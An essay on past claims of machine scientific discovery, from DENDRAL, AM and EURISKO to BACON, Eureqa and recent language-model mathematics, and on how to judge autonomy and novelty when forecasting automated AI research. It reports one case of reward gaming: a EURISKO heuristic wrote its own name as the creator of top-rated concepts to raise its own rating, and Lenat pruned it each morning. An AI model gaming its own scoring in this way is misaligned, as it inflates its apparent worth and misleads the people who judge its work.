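# What past claims of machine scientific discovery teach about forecasting autonomous AI research

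## What counts as an autonomous discovery?

Machine discovery is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to automate scientific research, in whole or in part. It began in the 1960s at Stanford University with DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. Researchers have since written programs that fit equations to data, propose mathematical concepts or direct laboratory robots, and in the 2020s many of them turned to large language models. At every stage, some builders have made discovery claims, which are public statements that a machine produced knowledge new to science. The word "discovery" has been used both when a program picked the best of several options its makers had laid out and when a program proved a theorem that nobody had proved, after a person typed in the question.

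The difference matters when such claims are used to forecast AI progress. Many forecasters want to know when AI systems will do the work of the people who build them (automated AI research), and a machine that makes discoveries in mathematics or biology looks like a sign that the date is near. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solutions to major mathematical problems as a warning sign. AI has now produced such solutions, and Aaronson has no patience with people who respond by naming a new sign.

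In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, staked $750 against an AI researcher's $250 that by 2030 no model would be "autonomously" writing number theory papers to the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. He conceded in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced new results on several long-standing problems. In an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt said that the condition had still not been met but that he expected it to be very soon. He also said he had been wrong to assume that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, since the models' best work so far covers "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

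Other forecasters rely on more direct evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026 they all came to think this would probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their biggest reason was an estimate by the evaluation group METR of how much AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic. That estimate measures AI's effect on AI research, which is the subject of the forecast. A discovery in number theory or cell biology is less direct evidence, and its strength depends on how much of the work the machine did.

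Dismissing all such claims is no safer than believing them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all underestimated it. Only AI company leaders had mostly overestimated it, and by a small margin.

### The steps of research

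*Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides research into six steps: formulating a question, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the data and communicating the result. Two more steps are easy to overlook because people usually do them before the machine starts or after it stops.

One part of a discovery is choosing the representation, which is the vocabulary of variables, operations and concepts used to describe the problem to the program. King (2026) makes the strong claim in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent. If the vocabulary lacks the right variable, the program can't find the law that contains it, however long it searches.

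The other is recognising that a result is important, and people can miss this as easily as machines. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which an online database tracks. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports finding one that a 1981 paper had answered in an offhand remark. The mathematicians who wrote that paper seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem, and 44 years later the database still listed the problem as open.

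Adding those two, and counting the design and execution of experiments together as testing, gives seven steps of research: choosing a problem, representing it, forming hypotheses, testing them, interpreting the outcome, recognising what matters and writing it up. A machine can be fully autonomous in one step and have no part in the next. King's example is the predictive neural network, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. People define the problem, fix the form of the inputs and outputs, select the training data and decide what counts as success. Within those limits, the network does something no person can do. The roles can also be reversed. Feng and colleagues describe a collaboration in which the machine supplied the overall strategy for a proof and the mathematicians worked out the details.

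Autonomy is therefore best judged by what share of the steps a machine carries out without human choices or repairs, and by how important those steps are. A system that runs a thousand experiments alone does a large share of the work, but if a person chose the question and threw out the bad data, that person made the decisions that the result depended on.

Existing tests of discovery systems cover the steps of discovery unevenly. Of the twelve benchmarks that Kramer and colleagues compare, eleven test how well a system analyzes results, but only three test how well it formulates a question. Ten of the twelve give the system no unexplained data and no room to ask a new question. High scores on such tests are therefore mostly evidence of how well a system performs the middle steps.

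### First to propose and justify

The computer scientist Jan Żytkow set out an older standard in *The melting pot of automated discovery*, written in 1999 after two decades of work on discovery programs. He defined a discoverer as the person who is "first to propose and justify" a new piece of knowledge, and wrote that machines should eventually meet the same standard. This definition excludes programs that only produce conjectures for other people to prove or only check someone else's conjectures. Being first also implies autonomy, because at that moment either no authority on the subject exists or the authorities believe something else.

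Żytkow also offered a weaker test for people who build such systems. Under this test, an agent discovers knowledge K if and only if it acquires K without using any source that already has K. A program can therefore discover a law that physicists have known for centuries, provided that nobody guided it to that law. Żytkow thought the test was fairly easy to apply to machines, since anyone can inspect the software's initial knowledge and method.

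That was reasonable in 1999, but language models have made it much harder. If a model was trained on a large part of the scientific literature, K may have been in its training data in some form, and nobody can list what the model retained. Feng and colleagues faced this problem with Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent (a language model that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as search and code). When one of Aletheia's solutions turned out to be in print already, they searched the log of its reasoning for signs of copying. They found none, but conceded that the model might have absorbed the solution during training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". For language models, the test that Żytkow meant as the easier one is therefore often harder to verify. A model cannot have taken a result from the literature if it appears nowhere there, but when the result has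 been published, it may be impossible to establish that the model found it independently.

Żytkow accepted that an autonomous discoverer could have help. Every human discoverer inherits methods, knowledge and data from other people, so a ban on help would hold machines to a higher standard than humans. In his account, autonomy comes in degrees. If one of two identical programs is given an extra method that overcomes some limitation, it becomes the more autonomous, because the other would need somebody to supply that method. Combining methods raises autonomy further, because the program can then carry out more steps in a row without outside help. A program also needs a way to notice that a step has failed and to decide what to try next. The weakness of this account is that almost any gain in ability counts as a gain in autonomy, and later writers have carefully distinguished the two.

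### New to whom?

Żytkow's two tests rest on a distinction that the philosopher Margaret Boden drew for human creativity, between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion applies this distinction to machine learning and points out that an idea that is new in history must also be new to the system that produced it. But an idea can be new to the system without being new in history, and much of the trouble with discovery claims comes from such cases. In science, a result is novel only if it is new to the scientific record. Prior art (earlier work, published or not, that already contains the result) rules out novelty, regardless of how much work the machine did.

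Feng and colleagues sort their agent's answers to Erdős problems by whether the agent worked out the solution itself and whether the solution was new. An "autonomous resolution" is the first correct solution as far as anyone can tell. An "independent rediscovery" is a correct solution that the agent apparently reached by itself but that someone had already published. A "literature identification" is a published answer that the agent found to a question the database listed as open. All three change the database entry from open to solved, so the number of solved problems is a poor measure of novelty.

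Some results are new in a deeper sense because they change a field's concepts. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti, whose argument Champion reconstructs, distinguishes three grades of novelty in molecular biology and genomics. At the lowest grade, a machine-learning model suggests another biological model of a familiar type. At the middle grade, it suggests that the type itself needs revision. At the highest, it changes the background theory that biologists use to conceptualise what they study. Ratti holds that machine learning reaches only the lowest grade in practice. He argues that it cannot reach the highest even in principle, because people have to use existing concepts either to label the training examples or to interpret the groupings the machine finds.

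Champion argues that a system built with existing concepts can still lead to new ones. For example, the designers of a network that predicts where an earthquake's aftershocks will strike must use an existing concept to label places as having had an aftershock or not. But those labels don't settle the open scientific question of how mainshocks and aftershocks relate to each other. Champion also complains that writers in this debate confuse automating science with advancing it. A network may push people towards a new concept that it could never have formulated itself, in which case the people and the machine produced the new concept together. That seems right, and it means that novelty and autonomy need to be judged separately.

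Building machines that form new concepts without such help is a separate problem. Kramer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet addressed the problem of creating a whole new theory, with its own theoretical terms and measuring devices.

### Scales of autonomy

In their survey, Kramer and colleagues grade discovery systems from level 0, where people do all the work, to level 5, where the system does, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. King, a co-author of the survey, has also published his own version, which uses the same six numbers but defines them differently.

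| Level | Kramer and colleagues | King |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Science without computers | AI carries out only the calculations and searches that people request |
| 1 | Computers help with one aspect, such as data analysis | The system performs one bounded task |
| 2 | The system fully automates an important part of the cycle | The system joins several tasks, while people repeatedly select and approve |
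| 3 | The system runs the full cycle in a restricted domain | The system chooses and runs experiments within a question that people set |
| 4 | The system works across several domains and has a limited ability to set its own goals | The system pursues subsidiary questions of its own within a broad domain |
| 5 | No aspect of science needs human intervention | The system identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods |

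The two columns agree best at level 3, a closed loop in which a machine's results determine its next experiment without a person in between. They agree less at the lower levels. Kramer and colleagues give AlphaFold 2 as an example of level 2, but it performs one bounded task, which is level 1 on King's wording. A statement that a system "reached level 2" therefore means little unless we know which scale it uses. The survey, finalized in December 2025, places no existing system at level 4 or 5.

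Neither scale measures the quality of the science. Kramer and colleagues continue the car analogy by pointing out that nearly every human driver is autonomous, but very few could win a Formula 1 race. King asks for separate reports on capability, generality, reliability and the significance of the results, and notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or wrong work.

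Feng and colleagues build that separation into their "Autonomous Mathematics Research Levels", which also take self-driving cars as the model. Each result receives a letter for autonomy and a number for significance. H means primarily human work, in which the AI did things like literature search or routine proofs that the authors could have supplied. A result is still rated H if a conversation with an AI only inspired a mathematician's key idea, even if the work would never have happened without that conversation. C means a collaboration in which both sides contributed something essential. A means the AI generated the core mathematical content without essential human intervention. The significance scale is 0 (negligible novelty, at the level of a student exercise), 1 (new, but too slight for a research paper), 2 (publishable in a good journal), 3 (worthy of the top five journals) and 4 (a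 breakthrough of generational importance).

Feng and colleagues define the letter A generously. A result can earn it even if people posed the question, corrected minor inaccuracies and wrote the paper. The comparison with cars makes this human contribution look smaller than it is. A passenger chooses the destination of even a fully self-driving car, and nobody thinks the car less autonomous for it, but choosing the question is a large part of the work in science. A result can therefore correctly receive an A even though its system falls well short of level 5 on either of the other scales.

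In February 2026 Feng and colleagues had no results to list at significance 3 or 4. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. That result plainly rates a 4. The letter is harder to assign because "working with" fits both C and A, and only a detailed account of who contributed which ideas could decide between them.

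### Assistants, agents, laboratories and scientists

King also sorts systems into four kinds. An AI scientific assistant supports particular research activities, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and executes a multi-step computational workflow, and may go from an idea to a finished report without any physical experiments. A self-driving laboratory selects, executes and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain, usually to optimise something, and can do so without an explicit hypothesis about why one experiment works better than another. King wants to reserve the term "AI Scientist" for a system that combines scientific knowledge, hypotheses, experiments and interpretation, and revises its hypotheses or theories in light of the results.

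These classes help show when a system's name overstates what it is. King classifies The AI Scientist, a well-known 2024 system, as an agentic system because it works only in software. That is not quite consistent with his own definition of an AI Scientist, which allows computational experiments. King also has a stake in the classification. His group built Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast, and the classification makes Adam the first AI Scientist. Even so, it is sensible to require that a system revise its hypotheses in response to evidence.

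### Four questions for every claim

Definitions of this kind earn their keep when applied to a particular claim, and four questions do most of the work.

Judging whether a discovery was autonomous requires a step-by-step account of what the machine did and what people chose or repaired, since the human part is often left out of press releases. The best source is a provenance record, a log of who or what made each choice on the way to a result. King wants every scientific claim to carry one that distinguishes human from machine contributions, and Feng and colleagues propose "human-AI interaction cards" for the same purpose. Nobody kept such a log for most historical cases, so one has to reconstruct it from papers, program code and the recollections of the people involved.

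A discovery has to be new. A search for prior art can show that a result isn't new but can't fully prove that it is, so Feng and colleagues call their own classification an upper bound on novelty. They had reason to be cautious, because after several earlier announcements that AI had solved Erdős problems, someone found the solution already in the literature.

Who gets credit for finding something first shows how contemporaries judged the machine's contribution, but it also depends on convention. Feng and colleagues reserve authorship for humans on principle, even where the AI produced all the mathematics, so a byline may not show who did the work.

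The verdict on a claimed discovery can change. Someone may find prior art years after the claim was celebrated, or a closer look at the program may show that the machine contributed less than people thought. Opinion can also move in the machine's favour. Litt still thinks that early-2025 claims about AI mathematics were "dramatically overhyped at the time", but he adds that many of them have since come true.

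## What did the discovery programs of the 1970s and 1980s find?

The discovery programs of the 1970s and 1980s found little that scientists did not already know. The clearest exception is a set of chemistry rules that a leading journal published in 1976. The other programs mostly rediscovered familiar mathematics and physics, and one designed the winning fleets for a war game. Their builders and critics argued for years over how much of each result came from the program, and usually ended up discussing the representation that people had given it.

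### DENDRAL and the rules of fragmentation

DENDRAL addressed a routine problem in organic chemistry, identifying an unknown compound. A chemist can put a sample in a mass spectrometer, which bombards the molecules with electrons, breaks many of them into charged fragments and records how common each fragment mass is. The chemist often knows the compound's formula, but a formula gives only the number of atoms of each element. Four carbon atoms, ten hydrogens and one oxygen can be connected in seven ways. Twenty carbons, forty-two hydrogens and one oxygen can form more than five million alcohols alone.

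Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford began work on the program in 1965. The program first used the spectrum to determine which groups of atoms the molecule had to contain and which it could not. A generator based on an algorithm of Lederberg's then listed every structure that met those constraints exactly once. Finally, the program predicted a spectrum for each candidate and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions matched the measurement.

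The predictions relied on rules about which bonds break. In ethers, for instance, a carbon next to the oxygen tends to lose a carbon group from its other side. Diethyl ether and methyl propyl ether have the same formula and a mass of 74 units, but this break leaves a fragment of mass 59 from the first and one of mass 45 from the second, so the spectrum helps tell them apart.

Chemists supplied these rules. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective by four of the people behind the program, called it the first expert system for scientific hypothesis formation. An expert system applies rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. Working chemists used the software. Clair Cheer, a visiting professor, showed that a later version of the generator helped identify an alcohol from a soft coral. But the chemist had chosen the compound and obtained the data,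 and the program's role was to ensure that no possible structure was overlooked.

For many families of compounds, nobody had worked out the fragmentation rules. The group therefore wrote Meta-DENDRAL, which inferred rules from the spectra of molecules whose structures were known. It first listed the bond breaks that could account for each peak. Then it searched for a description of the surroundings in which those breaks happened. It began with the most general description, a bond between any two atoms, and added one feature at a time, such as requiring that one of the atoms be nitrogen. It kept a more specific description if it explained the evidence better. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and tightened or dropped those that predicted peaks missing from the spectra.

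The group first checked that Meta-DENDRAL could recover rules chemists already knew for two classes of molecules. They then ran it on three related families of steroids, the mono-, di- and triketoandrostanes, which share a carbon skeleton but differ in their number of ketone groups. Nobody had reported rules for these families. Buchanan, Smith and colleagues published the program's rules in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976, in a paper that listed seven human authors.

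This discovery claim holds up because a program formulated rules that were new to the scientific record. But the program's autonomy was modest. People chose the families of molecules, supplied the spectra, decided which features of an atom the program could include in its rules, and gave it a simplified theory of which bonds could break. Chemists also judged the output. The rules were of a familiar type, which puts them at the lowest of Ratti's three grades of novelty. Meta-DENDRAL could fill a gap in the chemistry of fragmentation, but its vocabulary could not express a different theory of why molecules fragment.

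### AM's route from sets to numbers

Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted a program with no particular problem to solve. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) set out to model how mathematicians come up with concepts and conjectures, but not how they prove them. AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality, union and deleting an element. It had no concept of number and no means of proof. Each concept was a data structure with about 25 slots for things like its definition, examples and worth. Most of the slots were empty, and AM's only activity was to choose a slot and try to fill it.

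About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided these choices. Some proposed tasks and gave reasons for them, and others filled slots. AM put the proposed tasks on an agenda and repeatedly took the one with the best supporting reasons. Each new concept had its own empty slots, so the number of possible tasks grew quickly. The same heuristics had to suggest new directions and keep the program from following too many of them.

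AM's path to the prime numbers shows how these pieces worked together. When AM looked for examples of equal sets, it found very few, so it applied a heuristic for loosening any condition that almost nothing satisfied. The looser version tested only whether two collections had the same length. AM then used another heuristic to replace every collection with a standard one of the same size, made up of identical marks. Three marks could now stand for any collection of three things, which is a crude form of the number 3. Operations on collections became addition and multiplication. A heuristic for studying the inverse of any interesting operation led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another, for looking at extreme cases, led it to the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are the primes.

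AM conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, by restricting addition to primes and examining the sums. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reported in 1977 that AM had rediscovered "hundreds of common concepts" and theorems in one hour.

His own audit, *Evaluating AM* (1978), a draft of his thesis's evaluation chapter, was less flattering. It counts two hundred new concepts. About 130 were acceptable, in the sense that a mathematician might have considered them, but only about two dozen of those were significant. The remaining sixty or seventy were "real losers". One was an operation that tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, "True" or "False", into an unrelated set. AM also combined the operation "compose two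 operations" with itself, and then did the same with the result. The "hundreds of common concepts" in the 1977 abstract are hard to reconcile with two dozen significant ones.

Lenat wanted to count an idea as new only if neither he nor AM's user had already known it. If he had known it, he thought, his heuristics might have "unconsciously" encoded a path to it. People later raised a similar worry about "subconscious plagiarism" by language models, though in AM's case the prior knowledge would have entered through the programmer's choice of rules.

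By this standard, *Evaluating AM* credits the program with two unexpected ideas. One was a geometric use of Goldbach's conjecture: any angle between 0 and 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees (AM also allowed 0 and 1). The other concerned "maximally-divisible numbers", which have more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. AM defined these numbers and noticed a regularity in their prime factors, and Lenat developed a small theory about them. He later learned that AM had independently rediscovered both the definition and the regularity, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had published in 1915.

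Lenat wrote in his thesis that AM had found no "new-to-Mankind" mathematics "purely on its own", though it had inspired a couple of new results. The chapter *Evaluating AM* says that all the discoveries it describes came from unguided runs, and that a user who knew where to go could speed AM up by only a factor of two or three. But it also says that a person had to develop the best examples fully.

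AM's early success also didn't last. The journalist Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that after its first 200 or so discoveries, AM began to run out of good ones and produced concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Extrapolating from AM's early results would have greatly overestimated its later ones.

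### Why AM worked, and why it stopped

Lenat first blamed the decline on the heuristics. He had written them for sets, and AM could not produce better ones for the number theory it had reached. That explanation implied a simple remedy, which was to let the program discover new heuristics too.

Other researchers doubted that anyone could tell what had made AM work. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it to illustrate a wider complaint that AI researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them. Lenat had described a simple control loop in which AM repeatedly carried out the top task on its agenda. Ritchie and Hanna pointed out that some of the rules could not have worked as independent pieces within such a loop, and that the published versions of others relied on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". Much of the discovery work might therefore have taken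 place in procedures that Lenat had never explained. Human judgement also entered the search, because one rule raised the priority of any topic the user had recently mentioned.

Lenat conceded many of the details. He had often written several rules as a single block of code, so in practice AM had about 150 rules, some of them very large. But he insisted that the control loop was as simple as he had said and the complexity was in the rules. He also said that a basic source of AM's power was at a lower level, in writing and testing tiny programs in the Lisp programming language.

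That point was central to the fuller reply, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that representation plays a unique role in forming theories. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering the code. For example, a Lisp function that tests whether two lists are equal compares their first elements and then applies itself to the rest of each list. Deleting the comparison of first elements is a small, mechanical edit, but it leaves a function that tests whether the lists have the same length, which is a precursor of the concept of number.

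In most programming, deleting a random piece of a function leaves something useless. Such edits worked for AM because Lisp's designer, John McCarthy, had given the language deep ties to mathematics. Lenat and Brown accepted that any system that produced enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could read as sophisticated mathematics. They thought this was an interesting fact about Lisp and a reason to look for other languages with the same property.

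The explanation also accounted for the failure of Lenat's remedy. When he applied the same kinds of edit to heuristics written in Lisp, the resulting rules were almost always useless or worse, because Lisp had no natural relationship with heuristics. To make progress, he had to design a new language that suited heuristics in the way McCarthy's Lisp suited mathematics. It spread each heuristic over dozens of small slots, so that changing one slot usually produced a meaningful variant.

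This reply gives a plausible reason why simple methods produced real mathematics, but it moves much of the credit from the program's search to the language it searched in. Like the language, the heuristics brought human knowledge into the program. *Evaluating AM* calls them "compiled hindsight" from mathematicians.

Working at MIT, Haase (1987, *Discovery Systems*) rebuilt parts of AM and its successor and examined the heuristic that led AM from collections to numbers, its most impressive step. AM used the heuristic exactly once and could not repeat its most important invention. The heuristic could recognise only a few fixed kinds of similarity between lists, and the standard collections it produced had no structure on which it could work again. Haase also noted a less serious problem, that AM had made a class called "BAGS-OF-Ts" and Lenat had named it "Numbers". He admitted that one could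 treat the naming as a philosophical quibble, since addition and multiplication did follow.

It is uncertain how AM reached the prime numbers, its best-known discovery. In his summary, Lenat attributes them to the heuristic about extreme cases, but Haase attributes them to one about overlapping categories, which led AM to examine factorisations that were also pairs. A record of how AM produced each result would have settled the matter.

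### EURISKO and the Traveller tournaments

Lenat conceived AM's successor, EURISKO, in 1976. It treated its heuristic rules like any other concepts, so that rules could examine and modify other rules. He tried it in eight areas, including mathematics, circuit design and Lisp programming, but it became famous for its use in a game, *Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron*. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fight.

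Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program's fleets had won the national tournament in both 1981 and 1982. No one connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament. Each ship had about 50 parameters, and a fleet could include up to 100 different designs. The game's designers had modelled the problem and concluded that about twenty huge ships were best. Most entrants built similar fleets, and Lenat gave EURISKO one as its starting point.

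He also entered 146 concepts by hand, covering the weapons, the types of damage and how a game is played. EURISKO then altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to extract a design rule from the outcome. The first changes were random. Later the program had rules favouring more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour, and it used them to restrict further changes. Johnson put the total at about 10,000 battles, each lasting two to thirty minutes. That fits the 1,300 hours of computing that Lenat reported, an average of just under eight minutes per battle.

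EURISKO's winning fleet in 1981 had 96 ships, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured vessels with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent's twenty or so ships would sink about fifteen of EURISKO's in the first exchange and lose five in return. After five exchanges the opponent had nothing left. EURISKO also had a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. The program had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat survived for many rounds after the rest of its fleet was gone. If the main fleet was losing, the tiny ship could stay in the battle while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could then start again.

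Many of these ideas exploited gaps in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that such findings probably didn't apply much to real naval design. He argued that the program did well because few people had explored this space and because it had no common sense about what a fleet should look like.

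Each morning, after an overnight run, Lenat deleted heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those that he understood and liked. He therefore split the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

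Johnson describes a heuristic whose rating kept rising during one run, although it did nothing useful. It found the most highly rated new concepts and wrote its own name into the slot that recorded their creator. Without Lenat's morning checks, heuristics like this could have taken over more of the search.

The 60/40 split is only an estimate by an interested party, and no log supports it. Winning may also have been easier than it looked. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar though less extreme fleet, so at least one rival had moved in the same direction without EURISKO. Battles were tactically simple, and the contest depended mostly on fleet design, which favoured anyone who could simulate thousands of fleets. A fair test of EURISKO's heuristics would compare them with a plain random search given the same simulator and 1,300 hours. Lenat argued that there were too many possible designs for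 such a search to succeed, but a simple search that kept improving on the current winner would not need to try them all.

The 1982 win is better evidence that EURISKO had learned something general. The organisers had changed the rules to close the gaps, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless, and released the final version only a week or so before the event. Yet one of the program's general rules, that the best choice is usually nearly but not quite extreme, still applied. It soon led to an almost defenceless ship that played a key role in the new fleet. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won again, and he withdrew.

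EURISKO achieved less in established fields. In mathematics it considered another thousand concepts over about 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. But Lenat wrote that it had devised no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. In circuit design it produced a new memory cell, but the cell was easiest to build on the surface of a Möbius strip.

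For four decades, outsiders had to take most of this on trust. Lenat kept EURISKO's source code private, and in later years he said he no longer had a copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame, a programmer, describes finding it in November 2023 in an online archive of Stanford's old computer files. The files had been password-protected until Lenat's death that year. White_Flame thought the code "might be complete", and another enthusiast has since run EURISKO with almost no changes on a modern revival of its original Lisp system.

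This shows that EURISKO was a working program and gives researchers something to inspect, but it does not reproduce the tournament wins. Repeating them faithfully would require the program's concepts and ratings from the summer of 1981 and a list of what Lenat deleted and rewarded each morning. Haase's reconstruction is more informative about the mechanism and revealed limits in the AM design that the published successes had hidden. He observed that AM had made superintelligent machines seem imminent, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

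### BACON and Kepler's third law

While Lenat worked on mathematics, Pat Langley and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon University wrote programs that found laws in numerical data. They called the main series BACON, after the philosopher Francis Bacon. One of its best-known results was Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which states that D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to orbit the Sun.

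BACON found it using only a few rules. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity stays constant, it reports a law. The table shows these rules applied to three imaginary planets.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

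A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P, which rises. Since D/P falls as D²/P rises, it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which equals 1 for every planet. BACON has reached Kepler's third law in three steps, using rules that don't mention planets.

In 1992, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had already done the hard part, because BACON had received just the relevant data in just the right form. Somebody had to decide to compare the planets' distances from the Sun with their orbital periods. For Kepler, that choice depended on accepting that the planets go round the Sun. Astronomers couldn't measure the distances directly, so they had to work them out from the planets' changing positions in the sky. Kepler had been looking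 for order in the spacing of the planets since the 1590s, when he tried to explain it by nesting the five regular solids inside one another, but he didn't find the third law until 1618.

The choice of variables also affects how hard the search is. With two variables, BACON has one pair to consider at the start, but with ten it has 45, and most combinations don't lead to a law. The numbers in the table also have no measurement error. Langley, Simon and two colleagues also tried BACON on old measurements of Jupiter's moons, for which D³/P² ranged from about 51 to 58. The program could find the law there only after people had decided how much the ratio could vary and still count as constant.

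One version of the program, BACON.4, went some way towards supplying its own variables. Given the currents that different batteries produced in different wires, but only labels for the batteries and wires, it could assign each battery and wire a number that made the currents follow a regular pattern. The wires' numbers correspond to what physicists call resistance. The program had added a variable that was not in its data, although people had arranged the experiment so that a single hidden number per object would explain the results.

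### Eureqa and the physics in the scoring rule

The same objection came up again thirty years later, when computers could search a far larger space of equations. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program in *Science*, and a version of it became known as Eureqa. They recorded the motion of springs and pendulums, including the chaotic double pendulum. The program built formulas from variables and operations such as addition, multiplication and sines, kept those that scored best and varied them over many generations. Schmidt and Lipson reported that it had found laws of energy and momentum without any prior knowledge of physics.

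A conservation law identifies a quantity that stays constant as a system moves, but a trivial formula such as x − x is constant too. To exclude such formulas, Eureqa tested whether a formula correctly predicted how one variable changes relative to another. For a weight on a spring, in suitable units, the energy is proportional to x² + v², where x is position and v is velocity. If that quantity is constant, then dv/dx, the rate at which velocity changes with position, must equal −x/v. The recorded motion matches this prediction. The formula x − x gives no prediction for dv/dx, so it fails the test.

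Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer argued in a 2012 comment that this scoring method already contained the physics. In classical mechanics, Hamilton's equations relate changes in an object's position and momentum to its energy, and dividing one equation by the other gives a condition of the same form as Eureqa's test. For a single spring this adds little, because any conserved quantity will pass. In a system with several moving parts, however, a quantity can be conserved overall without passing the test for each part. Schmidt and Lipson had scored formulas on matched pairs of positions and velocities, which favoured the kind of quantity that Hamilton's equations describe.

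Eureqa's search still had value, because nobody had given the program the formula for the energy of a double pendulum, and finding it among so many candidates was difficult. But the claim that it used no prior knowledge of physics was too strong, since its results depended heavily on which variables Schmidt and Lipson supplied. When they supplied only positions, the program found equations for the geometry of the device. When they added velocities, it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found equations of motion. They then had to pick out the meaningful formula from a short list and recognise it as energy. King's point about the limits of a scientist's language applies here.

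Simon and Langley had a good answer to the original objection, because they had offered BACON as an explanation of how discovery is possible, not as a source of new physics. Many philosophers had held that logic applies to testing a hypothesis but that no method could account for thinking of one. Simon argued that scientists find hypotheses by the same kind of selective search that people use to solve puzzles. If a few general rules can get from a table of numbers to Kepler's law, that step doesn't require an unexplained flash of genius. For this purpose it is reasonable to give the program the variables, just as a biologist may study one organ at a time. The group also wrote other programs, including GLAUBER and DALTON, for the qualitative parts of chemistry.

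In 1990, Simon and Yulin Qin tested the idea on people by giving fourteen volunteers the distances and periods of the planets without telling them what the numbers meant. Four found Kepler's law, which supports Simon's view that ordinary problem-solving can get from data to a law. But since four volunteers could do this once they had the right two columns of numbers, the step BACON automated was probably not the one that took Kepler so long.

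## How much did people contribute to the first results new to science?

In most of the computer-aided discoveries published between 1986 and 2000, people chose the problem, decided how to represent it and judged which outputs mattered, while a program searched through more possibilities than a person could. Unlike most of what AM and BACON found, these results were new to science, and most appeared in ordinary scientific journals. How much people contributed varied widely. A person did almost everything in the best-known medical case, whereas the best-known mathematical result was a proof that people had sought for about sixty years and that a program completed after running for eight days.

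### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Raynaud's syndrome makes the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with the syndrome. He had done no experiments. Some medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that Raynaud's patients could have abnormally viscous blood, but nobody had connected the two findings in print.

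In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe the general method now called literature-based discovery. If one set of articles links A to B and another links B to C, then A may affect C. Here A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity and C is Raynaud's syndrome. The chain doesn't prove that A affects C, since A's effect on B may be too weak to matter, or B may be a symptom of C and not a cause. To judge whether a link is new, they check whether the two sets of articles cite each other and whether any other article cites both. They concede that someone may have thought of the link privately, and claim only that it is missing from the public record.

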